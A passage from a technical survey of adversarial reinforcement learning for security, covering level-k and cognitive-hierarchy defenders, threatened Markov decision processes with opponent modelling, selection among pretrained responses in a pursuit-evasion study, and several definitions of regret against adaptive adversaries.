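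Backhaus and colleagues then trained defenders at seven values of $p$ from 0.01 to 1 and tested each at all seven. Those trained below 0.10 did poorly at every test value, and the results levelled off from 0.20 upwards. The defender trained at $p=0.01$ did poorly even when tested at $p=0.01$, where in theory it should be the best, because with so few attacks in training the learner rarely visits the states that matter and estimates their values badly. Replacing the learned action in rarely visited states with the level-0 defender's action did not fix the policies. Backhaus and colleagues therefore trained at $p=0.2$ for the rest of the study, although they assumed a real attack rate of 1%. Any rare opponent in a training mixture may likewise need a larger share of the episodes than its true frequency.

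The study then used the trained defenders to judge whether the generator was worth having. It estimated that voltage deviations caused 108 dollars of damage per hour for each megawatt of generator capacity, assuming one sensitive customer and a cost of 300 dollars per incident. The energy was worth 80 dollars per megawatt-hour, so the generator did more harm than good on these figures. The calculation covers only the drift-and-strike adversary, and a level-1 adversary could cause more damage.

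### Computing each response instead of learning it

A learned response may fall short of the best response. Backhaus and colleagues switched to an algorithm that is guaranteed to converge on partially observed problems, but only to a local maximum. Nguyen, Zhu and Teixeira (2025) avoid this problem in *Bilateral Cognitive Security Games in Networked Control Systems under Stealthy Injection Attacks* by choosing a game in which they can compute every response.

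Their example is a network of ten nodes, each steering itself using messages from its neighbours. The adversary picks three nodes and adds false data to the messages those nodes send. The defender picks at most three nodes to monitor, and an alarm goes off if a monitored node's output carries too much energy. For a monitored set $M$ and an attacked set $T$, the disruption $D(M,T)$ is the largest total disturbance the adversary can cause with limited signal energy and without setting off an alarm.

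The level-0 defender picks its nodes at random. For each level the two players then choose

$$T_k \in \arg\max_T D(M_k,T), \qquad M_k \in \arg\min_M \Bigl[c(M) + \max_{i<k} D(M,T_i)\Bigr]$$

where $c(M)$ is the cost of the sensors. This differs from the standard models in two ways. The adversary responds to the defender at its own level, as if it could work out the defence before attacking. The defender prepares for the worst of all lower-level adversaries, where a cognitive hierarchy would take a weighted average.

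The adversary's problem is a semidefinite program, an optimisation with a linear objective in which certain matrices must have no negative eigenvalues. Such problems are convex, so a local optimum is also a global one. The defender's problem adds a yes-or-no choice for each sensor, which makes it harder, but solvers can still find the global optimum at this size. Some of the results for the ten-node network are:

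| Level | Monitored nodes | Cost against lower-level adversaries, sensors included | Disruption by an adversary that responds to this defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 2, 3 (random) | – | 817 |
| 1 | 4, 5, 8 | 16 | 408 |
| 3 | 1, 4, 5 | 41 | 713 |
| 10 | 5, 7, 9 | 182 | 665 |
| 11 | 1, 4, 9 | 198 | 322 |
| 17 | 4, 7, 9 | 319 | 316 |

The level-1 defender plans for a cost of 16, of which 3 is for sensors, but an adversary that adapts to it causes a disruption of 408. More reasoning does not reliably help, as the level-3 defender is far more exposed than the level-1 defender. The values in the third column never fall from one level to the next, because each level adds an attack to the defender's list. At level 17 the adversary's best reply is already on that list, so the planned and actual costs are equal and neither player changes its choice again.

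Because their computation is exact, Nguyen and colleagues can prove that the adversary's choices must stop changing. Once the adversary makes the same choice at two successive levels, it repeats that choice at all higher levels. This happens at the latest when the defender has listed every possible attack, and here 17 of the 120 possible sets of three nodes were enough. The final defence is the same one that a direct search against all 120 sets produces, so the random level-0 choice affects only how the procedure reaches it. In the level-k chain, by contrast, an error in level 0 can persist for ever. But by then the defender trained one level at a time is no longer exploiting a limited opponent, and the procedure has become a way of finding the best fixed defence against any attack.

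To be exact, the technique needs a linear system with known equations, and each side can choose its nodes only once. The adversary's program contains constraints for every possible attack set, of which there would be 19,600 in a network of 50 nodes. The technique also considers only fixed sensor placements, and moving the sensors at random might do better, as randomising did in the two-target game.

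### Choosing the levels

A designer has to choose level 0 before training starts. *Driver Modeling through Deep Reinforcement Learning and Behavioral Game Theory* (2020) lists three options from earlier work: uniformly random actions, one action repeated in every situation, and rules based on experience. Its own level-0 driver follows four rules, such as braking hard when the car ahead is close and getting closer. Rules are more realistic, but they expose the learner to a narrower set of situations than random actions do, so the level-1 policy gets less practice with the rest. Lee and colleagues thought a random adversary could be reasonable if it represented an intruder who understands computer networks better than electricity.

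The number of levels should depend on who is likely to attack. Using a smart-grid model, Sanjab and Saad (2016) found in *On Bounded Rationality in Cyber-Physical Systems Security* that a defender gained by departing from the equilibrium strategy against attackers with bounded rationality, but had less incentive to do so as the attackers' computing ability grew. Training results alone are a poor guide to when to stop, because improvement seemed to end at level 1 for the grid adversary and at level 17 in the network, and the level-k choices cycled in the two-target game.

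Against a mixture of levels, unlike against a single level, the defender's best response may need memory even if the defender sees the whole state. In a cognitive hierarchy, the trainer draws an adversary level at the start of each episode and keeps it fixed until the end. The defender does not know the level, but the adversary's earlier moves give evidence about it. Drawing a new level at every step would restore an ordinary MDP, but it would model an adversary whose depth of reasoning changes from move to move.

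Training against a mixture also takes more computation. A level-$K$ defender in the level-k model needs $K$ training runs, because the chain down to level 0 alternates between the two sides. In the cognitive hierarchy it needs $2K-2$ runs for $K \ge 2$, since nearly all the lower levels on both sides enter the calculation. In 2020, the driver study reported about 20 hours of training per level on one computer with a single graphics card. At that rate, a level-5 defender would take 100 hours in the level-k model and 160 in the cognitive hierarchy. Backhaus and colleagues found that a larger grid added little computation, but that computation grew exponentially with the number of players and observations.

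Training all levels at the same time takes less time than training them one after another, but each level learns against the current, unfinished version of the level below. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022), a study of a cooperative card game, argues that this also makes the policies more robust. The lower level starts out almost random and becomes more predictable as it learns, so the level above meets a wider range of situations than it would against the finished policy. *Combining a Meta-Policy and Monte-Carlo Planning for Scalable Type-Based Reasoning* (2023) trained five driving policies this way. More recent work on pursuit and evasion, such as *Evader-Agnostic Team-Based Pursuit Strategies in Partially-Observable Environments* (2025), keeps the responses to all levels and chooses among them during play.

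### What the defender can count on

If the computation is exact, the level-k defender has the highest possible return against the level-$(k-1)$ adversary. In a zero-sum game that return is at least the minimax value. With $\mu^*$ the minimax policy,

$$J(\mu_k,\nu_{k-1}) \ \ge\ J(\mu^*,\nu_{k-1}) \ \ge\ \min_\nu J(\mu^*,\nu)$$

The guarantee covers only $\nu_{k-1}$, and it weakens quickly if the real adversary differs slightly. Suppose the adversary has a 1% chance of departing from the model at each step and the discount is 0.99. About half of the discounted weight then falls on the steps from the first departure onwards, where the guarantee no longer applies. The defender may still do well there, but its training doesn't ensure it.

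A best response computed from given starting states may play badly, even against the right opponent, in situations that the two policies never reach from those states. Kalanther and colleagues point out that this can happen with an exact best response, and that a learned one also gets too little practice in these situations. A sensor fault or a switch between policies could put the defender in one of them.

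A best response can also be easy to predict, because it may always take the same action in a given state. *CyGym* (2025), a simulation framework for network security, raises this objection to an earlier model with three hand-specified attacker levels, whose defence is deterministic where a mixed strategy might be needed. The designer can measure this weakness by freezing the finished defender and training a new adversary against it, which is a single-agent problem like the one that produced the defence. The defender's loss to this adversary shows how much it could lose to someone who has studied it, though the true loss is larger if training stops short of the best attack.

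## Defending when the opponent's level is unknown

A level-k defender's guarantee covers only the adversary one level below it, and a deployed defender rarely knows its adversary's level. It can, however, adapt to the adversary's moves during play. It can either forecast the adversary's behavior and respond to the forecast, or choose among responses trained beforehand for every level.

### Threatened Markov decision processes

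*Reinforcement Learning under Threats* (Gallego, Naveiro and Rios Insua, 2018) proposed the threatened Markov decision process (TMDP) as a model for the forecasting approach. A TMDP is the tuple $(S, A, O, P, r, p)$. The states $S$, the defender's actions $A$, the adversary's actions $O$, the transition rule $P$ and the reward $r$ are those of a Markov game. The last element, $p(o|s)$, is the defender's forecast of the probability that the adversary takes action $o$ in state $s$.

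A TMDP models the situation from the defender's side only and represents the adversary through the defender's forecast of its behaviour, whereas a Markov game also specifies what the adversary wants. The idea comes from adversarial risk analysis, a branch of decision theory used to advise one party to a conflict, which treats the other's behaviour as uncertain. Methods such as minimax-Q assume that the players know each other's payoffs, which is unrealistic in security because attackers conceal what they can.

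The 2018 paper covered defenders only up to level 2, with a single model of the adversary. *Opponent Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues, 2019) added level-3 defenders and combinations of several adversary models. Its latest version compares the method with competitors from as late as 2024. The paper describes a fighter pilot as an example of a TMDP but reports no air-combat experiment. The pilot's state includes both aircraft's positions and remaining missiles, and the pilot forecasts enemy manoeuvres such as launching or withdrawing.

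Q-learning needs two changes to work in a TMDP. The table has an entry for every combination of state, defender action and adversary action, and the value of the next state is an average over the forecast:

$$Q(s,a,o) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a,o) + \alpha\Bigl[r + \gamma \max_{a'} \sum_{o'} p(o'|s')\,Q(s',a',o')\Bigr]$$

To choose an action, the defender averages over the forecast again and usually takes the action with the highest result:

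$$Q(s,a) = \sum_o p(o|s)\,Q(s,a,o)$$

If the forecast is correct and never changes, the defender's problem is the averaged MDP that a trainer gets by freezing the adversary. Separate entries for the adversary's actions become useful when the forecast changes. In a game with a single state, the value of future play is the same for every pair of actions, so the entries differ only in payoff and the defender can act on a new forecast at once. In a game with many states, the entries also contain older forecasts of later play, so they lag behind the new one. The rule converges if the adversary's policy is stationary, but a learning adversary's policy changes over time.

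### Forecasting the adversary

The simplest forecast treats the adversary as non-strategic and counts its moves. The defender starts with a small artificial count for each action to express its prior opinion, and adds one whenever it sees that action. The forecast for an action is its count divided by the total. For example, if two actions each start with a count of one and the defender then sees the first six times and the second twice, the forecast is 70% and 30%. Since old moves weigh as much as new ones, the forecast adapts slowly to an adversary that changes. To adapt faster, the defender can multiply all the counts by a factor below 1 before each addition. With a factor of 0.8, the forecast depends mostly on roughly the last five moves.

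A defender that best-responds to these counts is at level 1. Its level-0 adversary is the policy estimated from the counts, whereas in the power grid the designer wrote down the level-0 policy in advance.

A level-2 defender assumes that the adversary is forecasting too. It keeps a second table, $\hat Q_1$, with its estimate of what each action is worth to the adversary. After each step it has seen both actions, its own reward $r_D$, the adversary's reward $r_A$ and the next state $s'$, and it does the following:

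1. Update the adversary's table as a level-1 adversary would, with $\hat p(a'|s')$ the forecast that such an adversary would make by counting the defender's moves:

$$\hat Q_1(s,o,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha_1)\,\hat Q_1(s,o,a) + \alpha_1\Bigl[r_A + \gamma \max_{o'} \sum_{a'} \hat p(a'|s')\,\hat Q_1(s',o',a')\Bigr]$$

2. Turn this table into a forecast $p(o'|s')$. The adversary takes the action that looks best in $\hat Q_1$ most of the time and a random action otherwise.
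3. Update the defender's own table with the TMDP rule, its reward $r_D$ and the new forecast.

A level-k defender keeps k tables. All of them learn from the same stream of experience, so no level needs a separate training run, and computing time grows only linearly with the level. In one set of small experiments, a plain Q-learner took 10.9 seconds, level 1 took 18.6, level 2 took 25.7 and level 3 took 34.5. However, the defender does not learn an exact best response, because every table learns against an estimate that is still changing.

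### Weighing several models

A defender that does not know the adversary's level can hold several models at once. Gallego and colleagues give each model $M_i$ a count $n_i$, which goes up by one each time the model correctly predicts the opponent's move. The defender then averages the models' forecasts, weighting each by its model's share of the total count. These weights come from one opponent's behaviour rather than from an assumed population of players, as in the cognitive hierarchy. The list of models can also include players outside the hierarchy, such as a minimax player.

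Although the method is called Bayesian, these weights change more slowly than they would under Bayes' rule. Suppose one model predicts 90% of the adversary's moves and another predicts 50%. Their weights settle at 64% and 36%, in proportion to their success rates. Bayes' rule would multiply each model's weight by the probability it had given to the observed move, so the better model would end up with nearly all the weight. The slower method makes less use of the evidence, but it keeps some weight on the other model in case the adversary changes.

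The two-target game shows how the weighting works and how an adversary could exploit it. Suppose the defender has two models, a level-1 adversary that strikes A and a level-2 adversary that strikes B, each starting with a count of one. Guarding A is right as long as the chance of a strike there is above 20%. The defender therefore guards A until it has seen four strikes at B, which raise the level-2 model's weight to 5/6, and then switches to B.

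An adversary that knows this rule strikes B four times, and the defender loses 1 each time. It then strikes A, and the defender loses 4. That strike lowers the weight of the level-2 model to 5/7, so the defender returns to A, and the adversary must strike B four more times before the defender leaves A again. The defender loses 8 over five rounds, or 1.6 per round, which is twice the minimax loss. A defender that learns from its opponent's behaviour can do much better than minimax if the opponent doesn't know this, but much worse if it does.

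### The friend-or-foe game

Gallego and colleagues took their main test from AI Safety Gridworlds, a 2017 collection of small environments for testing safety problems in reinforcement learning. The defender chooses between two identical boxes, one holding a reward of 50 and the other a penalty of 50. The adversary decides where to put each. It estimates how often the defender picks each box, giving recent choices more weight, and puts the reward in the box the defender is less likely to pick according to that estimate.

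In the simplified version, the defender only chooses a box, and does so 5,000 times. The defenders initially explored by choosing at random 10% of the time.

| Defender | Average reward | Implied share of correct boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learner with no model of the adversary | about −20 | 30% |
| Level 1, counting recent moves | about 0 | 50% |
| Level 2 | about 40 | 90% |

A coin flip would earn 0, so the plain Q-learner does worse than chance. It tends to return to the box that has given the most reward, which this adversary punishes. The level-1 defender does as well as the minimax policy, and the level-2 defender earns most of the available reward. If the exploration rate stays at 10%, even a defender that always knew the right box would average only 45.

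Level 2 does so well because the adversary is very easy to predict from its own perspective. It always puts the reward in the box the defender has chosen less often in recent rounds, so a defender that alternates between the boxes finds the reward in every round after the first, no matter how fast the adversary's estimate changes.

The adversary in this game is not a level-1 Q-learner, so the level-2 defender succeeded with a model that was wrong in its details. Gallego and colleagues count this as robustness. They also had to guess the adversary's rewards, and assumed that its gain equals the defender's loss. Replacing these rewards with 1 and −1, or with 1 and 0, gave similar results. But all three versions assume the adversary wants the same outcome, so they do not test a defender that is mistaken about the adversary's goal.

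In the full version, the defender walks through a room to the boxes and receives a reward of -1 for each step. The Q-learner lost and the level-2 defender won again. A defender that combined a level-1 and a level-2 model of the adversary also earned positive rewards, although the adversary fits neither model. The learning rates made almost no difference to the level-2 defender's result, but less exploration raised its average reward, which was about 15 with an initial exploration rate of 50%, between 41 and 43 with 10%, and between 46 and 49 with 1%.

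Other experiments went beyond a single adversary and a small table of values. In one, two attackers each hit one of three positions, and the defender had two units to place. A defender that counted the attackers' moves was harder to exploit than a plain Q-learner, but both attackers used the same rule and always hit the same position, so the game was close to one against a single attacker. In another, two players collected coins on a grid, with a linear formula in place of the table. The level-2 player did better than a plain Q-learner, and replacing the formula with a neural network did not improve results significantly. The method remains mostly untested on large problems.

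### The cost of overestimating an opponent

Adding levels to the defender does not always help. When Gallego and colleagues matched a level-2 defender with a level-2 adversary in the two-box game, each side chose each box half the time, to within 0.2 percentage points, and the rewards averaged zero. Those are the equilibrium frequencies, but a player who alternates predictably would also produce them. A level-3 defender exploited the level-2 adversary but gained no advantage against a weaker, level-1 adversary.

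A level-1 adversary counts the defender's choices and puts the reward where the defender has gone least. A level-2 adversary expects the defender to look where the reward has been most often, so it puts the reward where it has been least often. A level-3 defender prepares for the level-2 adversary by forecasting from the adversary's past placements. This fails against a level-1 adversary, which reacts to the defender's choices instead.

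Gallego and colleagues had the level-3 defender weigh a level-1 and a level-2 model of the adversary. As it played, it put most of the weight on the level-1 model, the correct one, and its rewards recovered. They conclude that a level-2 defender copes with many opponents without a mixture of models, but a level-3 defender needs one. When no mixture is available, they suggest starting at a low level and trying the next level up for a while to see if it earns more reward. But a learning adversary will change in response to the trial, so the comparison may not hold for long.

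Overestimation is also dangerous in the game of Chicken, where the players' interests are only partly opposed. Each player yields or stands firm. If both yield, both get 0. If one yields, it gets −2 and the other gets 1. If both stand firm, both get −4. There are two equilibria without randomising, and in each of them one player yields. Gallego and colleagues played the game repeatedly against two learning opponents. WoLF-PHC, from 2001, adjusts its policy slowly while it is winning and quickly while it is losing. LOQA, from 2024, assumes that the other player is a Q-learner and chooses its own moves to influence what that learner comes to value. The table gives the defender's payoff at the outcome where play settled:

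| Defender | Against WoLF-PHC | Against LOQA |
|---|---|---|
| No model of the opponent | not reported | −2 |
| Level 1 | −2 | −2 |
| Level 2 | 1 | −4 |
| Weighted mixture of models | not reported | −2 |

Against WoLF-PHC, the level-2 defender stood firm and its opponent gave way. The defender predicted that LOQA would give way too, but LOQA never did, and both players ended up with the worst outcome. The defender with several models recognised that LOQA was committed to standing firm, so it gave way. The results against POLA, another recent method for steering a learning opponent, followed the same pattern.

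Gallego and colleagues present the mixture's −2 as the best available result, which is true once the opponent has committed. But the opponent also got the outcome it wanted, and a defender that reliably yields to commitment gives its opponents a reason to commit. No single level was best against both opponents, so weighing models is better than fixing a level, though the experiment cannot show how well weighing protects a defender whose opponents know it is being used.

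### Matching Pennies and a rival method

*Model-Based Opponent Modeling* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) builds a hierarchy of imagined opponents during play. The agent first fits a level-0 opponent to the actions it has seen. It then tries out sequences of opponent moves in a learned simulator to find the opponent's best reply to the agent's current policy, and adjusts the model towards that reply to get a level-1 opponent. Repeating the procedure produces higher levels. The agent acts on a mixture of all the levels, giving each a weight that depends on the probability that level assigned to the opponent's recent actions.

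Yu and colleagues tested the method, MBOM, mainly on larger tasks. As a goalkeeper in a football task, it won 59.5% of games against strikers with a fixed policy, 51.3% against strikers that kept learning and 64.2% against strikers that predicted the goalkeeper's actions. The best of the four other methods won 44.4%, 36.6% and 31.1%, respectively. Without the imagined higher levels, MBOM did about as well against fixed opponents but worse against the learning and predicting ones. Modelling an opponent's reasoning therefore helped only when the opponent was adapting. Yu and colleagues also proved that the bound on the method's error grows as levels are added, although more levels make it more likely that one resembles the real opponent.

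Gallego and colleagues compared the two methods on Matching Pennies. Each player shows one side of a coin, and the defender scores 1 if the sides match and −1 otherwise. In equilibrium, both players choose each side with equal probability and the defender's average score is 0. The defender that weighs several models used one that counts the opponent's moves and one that assumes a level-1 opponent.

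| Opponent | Weighted mixture of models | MBOM |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Learner | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Learner that predicts the defender | 0.86 | 0.14 |

An average of 0.86 means winning 93% of rounds, and 0.14 means winning 57%. The plain Q-learner did not exploit any of the three opponents. The gap in the last row is large, but the test suits the simpler method. Matching Pennies has a single state and known rules, whereas Yu and colleagues designed MBOM for large environments that the agent has to learn. An opponent that predicts the defender's next move is also close to the level-1 model that the weighted defender already includes. The comparison still shows that a simple method is enough when the game is small and the models are about right.

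### What the defender has to see

All these forecasts depend on information that attackers often hide. Gallego and colleagues assume that each player sees the other's actions and rewards once both have moved. They argue that this is reasonable in security work because defenders can routinely learn what an attacker did and what damage it caused from intrusion logs, forensic traces and after-action reports. They suggest that if the information is noisy or late, the defender could replace the forecast with an estimate of the hidden actions and leave the rest of the method unchanged, but they have not tested this. They consider the standard models that drop the assumption entirely to be intractable beyond toy problems.

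The defence is more convincing for actions than for rewards. A log may show which files an intruder copied but not how much the intruder valued them, and the level-2 update uses that value to predict the next move. In the friend-or-foe game, the defender had to guess this value. Logs also miss attacks that nobody detected, so a defender that counts only detected attacks will underestimate the methods that work best against it.

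### Choosing among pretrained responses

The forecasting approach learns everything during play, whereas a defender that has already trained a response to every level only has to choose among those responses during play. *Bounded-Rational Pursuit-Evasion Games* (Guan, Maity and colleagues, 2020) does this for a pursuer and an evader moving through a windy area. It computes policies for both sides level by level, starting from players who pick one of four headings at random. During the game, each player estimates the other's level as the one that makes the observed movements most likely, then plays one level higher. Each player can compute policies only up to a certain level, so it may be unable to play one level above an opponent who has already reached that limit.

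This rule looks like common sense, and Kalanther and colleagues examined it in October 2026. They treat the trained responses $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_{K+1}$ as a fixed library. Each episode has one hidden adversary level, as in training against a cognitive hierarchy, and level $k$ occurs with a known probability $w(k)$. At every step a selector looks at what the defender has observed so far and picks the response that supplies the next action. With $\mu_\sigma$ the policy that results from selector $\sigma$, and $\nu_k$ the level-$k$ adversary, the aim is

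$$\max_{\sigma} \sum_{k=0}^{K} w(k)\, J(\mu_\sigma, \nu_k)$$

The objective does not reward identifying the adversary. Guan and colleagues' rule is one possible selector, but it may not be the best.

The first is that some mistakes cause larger losses than others. In the two-target game, suppose the defender correctly believes it has a 70% chance of facing a level-2 adversary, which strikes B, and a 30% chance of facing a level-1 adversary, which strikes A. Responding to the likelier level means guarding B, with an average loss of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. Guarding A has an average loss of only 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. The rule picks the worse action despite the defender's correct beliefs, because it ignores that an undefended strike on A does more damage than one on B. Training a better classifier would not help, since standard training treats all wrong guesses as equally bad.

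The second reason is that best responses are weak in positions their training games never reached. Switching between responses leads to such positions, so the matching response may play badly even when the classifier identifies the level correctly. The classifier has a similar problem if it learns from games in which the defender used one response throughout, because its choices in real play produce different games.

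### What the pursuit-evasion experiment found

Kalanther and colleagues tested these arguments on a 25 by 25 grid with buildings. The defender is a team of two pursuers. One flies above the buildings and sees a wide area. The other moves at the evader's height and sees less, but only it can capture the evader. The evader tries to reach a destination that the pursuers do not know. An episode lasts at most 100 steps, and the only reward comes at the end, for the capture or for reaching the destination. Buildings often hide the evader, so the pursuers' movements affect what they can learn about it.

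The evader's levels ran from 0 to 8, with a level-0 evader that mixes a route planner with random movement. The library held nine pursuer policies, one for each evader level. Kalanther and colleagues trained each policy separately for 20 million steps and slightly perturbed the opponent's policy in each run. They then compared three ways of choosing from the library:

- An offline classifier learned to recognise the evader's level from recorded games between fixed pairs of policies. The defender then used the response to the level it considered most likely.
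- An on-policy classifier worked the same way but learned from games in which its own guesses had determined the pursuers' behaviour.
- A reward-trained selector learned by reinforcement learning which response to use at each step. Nobody told it the evader's level, and its only signal was the reward.

The reward-trained selector's return was 11.2% higher than the on-policy classifier's and 19.8% higher than the offline classifier's. The on-policy classifier therefore beat the offline one by about 8%, so training on its own games helped but closed less than half of the gap to the selector.

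The classifiers' accuracy followed the same order. The offline classifier grew less accurate after about five steps because its choices led to positions unlike those in its training data. The on-policy classifier generally became more accurate as it saw more of the game. Its remaining shortfall therefore had to come from either its remaining wrong guesses or the rule that turned its guesses into responses.

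Two further results suggest that the selection rule matters. Kalanther and colleagues found that the reward-trained selector used the response made for the evader's true level only intermittently. Late in an episode, it did so no more often than a random choice among the nine responses would (about 11% of the time). Yet it had the highest return of the three.

Kalanther and colleagues also built an oracle that is told the opponent's true level after a delay. It follows a classifier's choices until then and uses the matching response for the rest of the game. The oracle did worse as the delay grew, eventually falling below the reward-trained selector. They take this as a sign that the matching response is no longer the best continuation after other responses have shaped the game.

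The oracle result is weaker evidence than it looks. An oracle that learns the level at the last step is almost the same as the classifier it has followed until then, so any advantage from learning the level at the start must shrink as that information is delayed. A better test would start all nine responses from the same mid-game positions and compare their results directly. The selector's choices are stronger evidence, although they would also look random if several responses were equally good late in the game. Kalanther and colleagues checked that the library was not nine copies of one policy. From the start of an episode, the matching response won 32% more often on average than the others, and the responses chose clearly different actions, but policies can reach the same capture by different routes.

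The study also compared the selector with a policy that chose the pursuers' movements directly, without a library, and trained against the same range of evaders. The two reached a similar return, and the selector needed 60% fewer training steps. Kalanther and colleagues do not count the steps used to train the library because both methods need the trained evaders. But under the level-k recursion, producing evaders up to level 8 requires pursuers only up to level 7. Training the library's two highest pursuers takes another 40 million steps, and the selector saved at most 24 million, so it reduces total training only when the library already exists.

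Kalanther and colleagues tested the selector on evaders with the same levels as those in training, and they trained it on the probabilities with which those levels appeared. A real adversary might be at none of the nine levels, might change its level during an episode, or might come from a population with a quite different mix. The selector would then be choosing among responses to opponents it does not face. Gallego and colleagues did test their defender on an adversary that none of its models described, though in a game with only two choices. Kalanther and colleagues also did not include an evader that had trained against the finished selector. Such an evader could learn to imitate one level and then act like another, as the adversary in the two-target game does when it strikes B four times before turning to A.

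## What regret means in adversarial reinforcement learning

Kalanther and colleagues judged their selector by its average return over a known mix of adversary levels. Many other papers minimise regret, the gap between a defender's return and a benchmark, but they use at least four different benchmarks.

| Quantity | Question it answers | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| External regret | Would one fixed policy have done better against the adversaries that came? | Another policy, against the same adversaries |
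| Policy regret | Would one fixed policy have done better, given how the adversary would have reacted to it? | Another policy, against the adversary's reaction to it |
| Minimax regret | How far might the defender fall short of someone who knew the adversary? | The best response to each possible adversary |
| Attack loss | How much can an attack take away from this policy? | The same policy without an attack |

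The four can favour opposite policies. Suppose a defender has to choose between P and Q, which earn these average returns per episode:

| Policy | No attack | Weak attacker | Strong attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Q | 5 | 5 | 3 |

Max-min training picks Q, because its worst return is 3 and P's is 2.

### Regret over many episodes

Let $\mu_t$ and $\nu_t$ be the policies that the defender and the adversary use in episode $t$, and $\Pi$ the set of policies the defender could have used. External regret after $T$ episodes is

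$$\max_{\mu\in\Pi}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[J(\mu,\nu_t)-J(\mu_t,\nu_t)\bigr]$$

The formula replaces the defender's policies with the best single policy in hindsight and keeps the adversary's policies the same. If the strong attacker appears in 10 of 100 episodes and the weak one in the rest, a defender that always uses Q earns 480. Always using P would have earned 920, so the external regret is 440. P is the better fixed policy unless the strong attacker appears in more than five-sixths of episodes.

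*Beyond Worst-case Attacks* (Liu, Deng et al., 2024) applies regret to defenders whose observations an attacker alters. Regret shows how much reward a defender loses under weaker attacks by training for the worst one, since the regret benchmark rises as the attacks weaken.

The calculation assumes that the adversary would have done the same whatever the defender did. Suppose instead that the attacker sends the strong attack whenever the defender used P in the previous episode, and the weak attack otherwise. Policy regret allows for this. With $f_t$ the adversary's rule for answering the defender's policies up to episode $t$, it is

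$$\max_{\mu\in\Pi}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[J(\mu,f_t(\mu,\dots,\mu))-J(\mu_t,f_t(\mu_1,\dots,\mu_t))\bigr]$$

The first term is what the defender would have earned by using $\mu$ from the start, with the adversary reacting to that. Against the attacker that punishes P, the long-run averages per episode are:

| Defender | Return | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always P | 2 | 1 | 3 |
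| Always Q | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| P and Q in turn | 6.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

Always using P has lower external regret than always using Q, although it earns less than half as much. A defender who always uses Q faces only weak attacks, against which P would have earned 10, but the attacks are weak only because the defender does not use P.

*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) introduced the term policy regret for this reason. The paper points out that external regret compares the defender with someone who plays a different sequence of actions while the adversary still reacts to the original one, which cannot happen. External regret can also make a bad algorithm look good. Suppose the adversary responds to a certain action by making every option as bad as possible in the next round. An algorithm that keeps repeating this action has almost no external regret,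 because all the alternatives do equally badly.

*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) raises the converse question of whether low policy regret implies low external regret. It does not, because the defender that always uses Q has a policy regret of 0 but an external regret of 5 per episode.

Policy regret is also limited, because its benchmark is the best fixed policy. A defender that alternates between P and Q beats both fixed policies, since it collects 10 before each punishment and plays Q during the punishment. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines Repeated Policy Regret, whose benchmark includes strategies that change over time and respond to the history of play.

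The main illustration is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting always earns a player more in the current round but both players do better if both cooperate. When both minimise external regret, average play settles on mutual defection, worth 0.2 each per round. If both play tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other's last move, each earns 0.6. Tit-for-tat still incurs external regret in every round, because defecting against the same cooperative moves would have earned more. Repeated Policy Regret takes into account that the other player would have stopped cooperating. Zero-sum games offer no such gain from cooperation, but external regret makes the same mistake there of assuming the opponent's moves would stay the same.

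### Adversaries with limited memory

An adversary with unlimited memory can make policy regret impossible to control. Arora and colleagues describe one that responds only to the defender's first action. If that was a particular action $y$, the defender suffers the maximum loss in every later round, whatever it does. Otherwise, it loses nothing. External regret is zero because no later action would have helped. But if the defender started with $y$, policy regret grows with every round, because any other first action would have avoided the loss.

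The usual remedy is to assume that the adversary has bounded memory. Arora and colleagues define an adversary as $m$-memory-bounded if its behaviour depends only on the defender's current action and the previous $m$ actions. An adversary with $m=0$ is called oblivious, and external and policy regret are the same against it. The attacker that punishes P has $m=1$, as does a cost for switching between actions. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) extends this idea to Markov games, where the adversary reacts to whole policies. It counts the current policy as part of the memory, so the attacker that punishes P has a memory of 2 by this count.

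Bounded memory differs from limits on depth of reasoning or accuracy of choice because it does not make an adversary weak within an episode. Nguyen-Tang and Arora give their adversary unlimited computing power and let it plan its reaction to every possible sequence of policies in advance. An adversary with a memory of 1 sees only the current policy, but it can still answer with the most damaging reply. Against an adversary that does so, the benchmark in policy regret is the minimax value. If the adversary pursues a goal of its own, the benchmark becomes the Stackelberg value, the best return available to a player who commits first and lets the other respond.

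The adversaries in level-k models can have any amount of memory:

- A level-k adversary that has finished training has a memory of 0. It may respond to the defender's moves within an episode, but its policy is the same however the defender played in earlier ones.
- The level-1 adversary that Gallego and colleagues describe counts all the defender's past moves equally, so its memory is unbounded.
- If that adversary discounts old counts, its memory fades. Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, extends the theory to adversaries whose memory is unbounded but fades geometrically.

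External regret is adequate for testing a defender against a set of fixed opponents, but it can be misleading when the opponent observes the defender and adapts, as in many security settings.

Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues note that an early deviation can change what both players see and do long afterwards, even if each has a short memory. For example, two players using tit-for-tat each remember only one round, but after a single defection they take turns defecting forever. Efficient learning also needs restrictions beyond bounded memory. Nguyen-Tang and Arora assume that the adversary follows a fixed rule and responds similarly to similar policies, and Arora makes comparable assumptions when both players see only part of the state.

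### Regret over a set of possible adversaries

Minimax regret applies before play starts, when the defender knows only that its opponent belongs to some set $N$:

$$\min_{\mu}\ \max_{\nu\in N}\ \Bigl[\max_{\mu'} J(\mu',\nu)-J(\mu,\nu)\Bigr]$$

For each adversary, the inner maximum is the highest return a defender could get if it knew which adversary it would face. When the adversary set includes all three columns of the first table, these maxima are 10, 10 and 3. P's regrets are therefore 0, 0 and 1, and Q's are 5, 5 and 0. Minimax regret picks P, whose largest regret is 1. If the defender can draw a policy at random before each episode, playing P with probability 5/6 and Q otherwise reduces the largest expected regret to 5/6, whereas max-min would still use Q every time.

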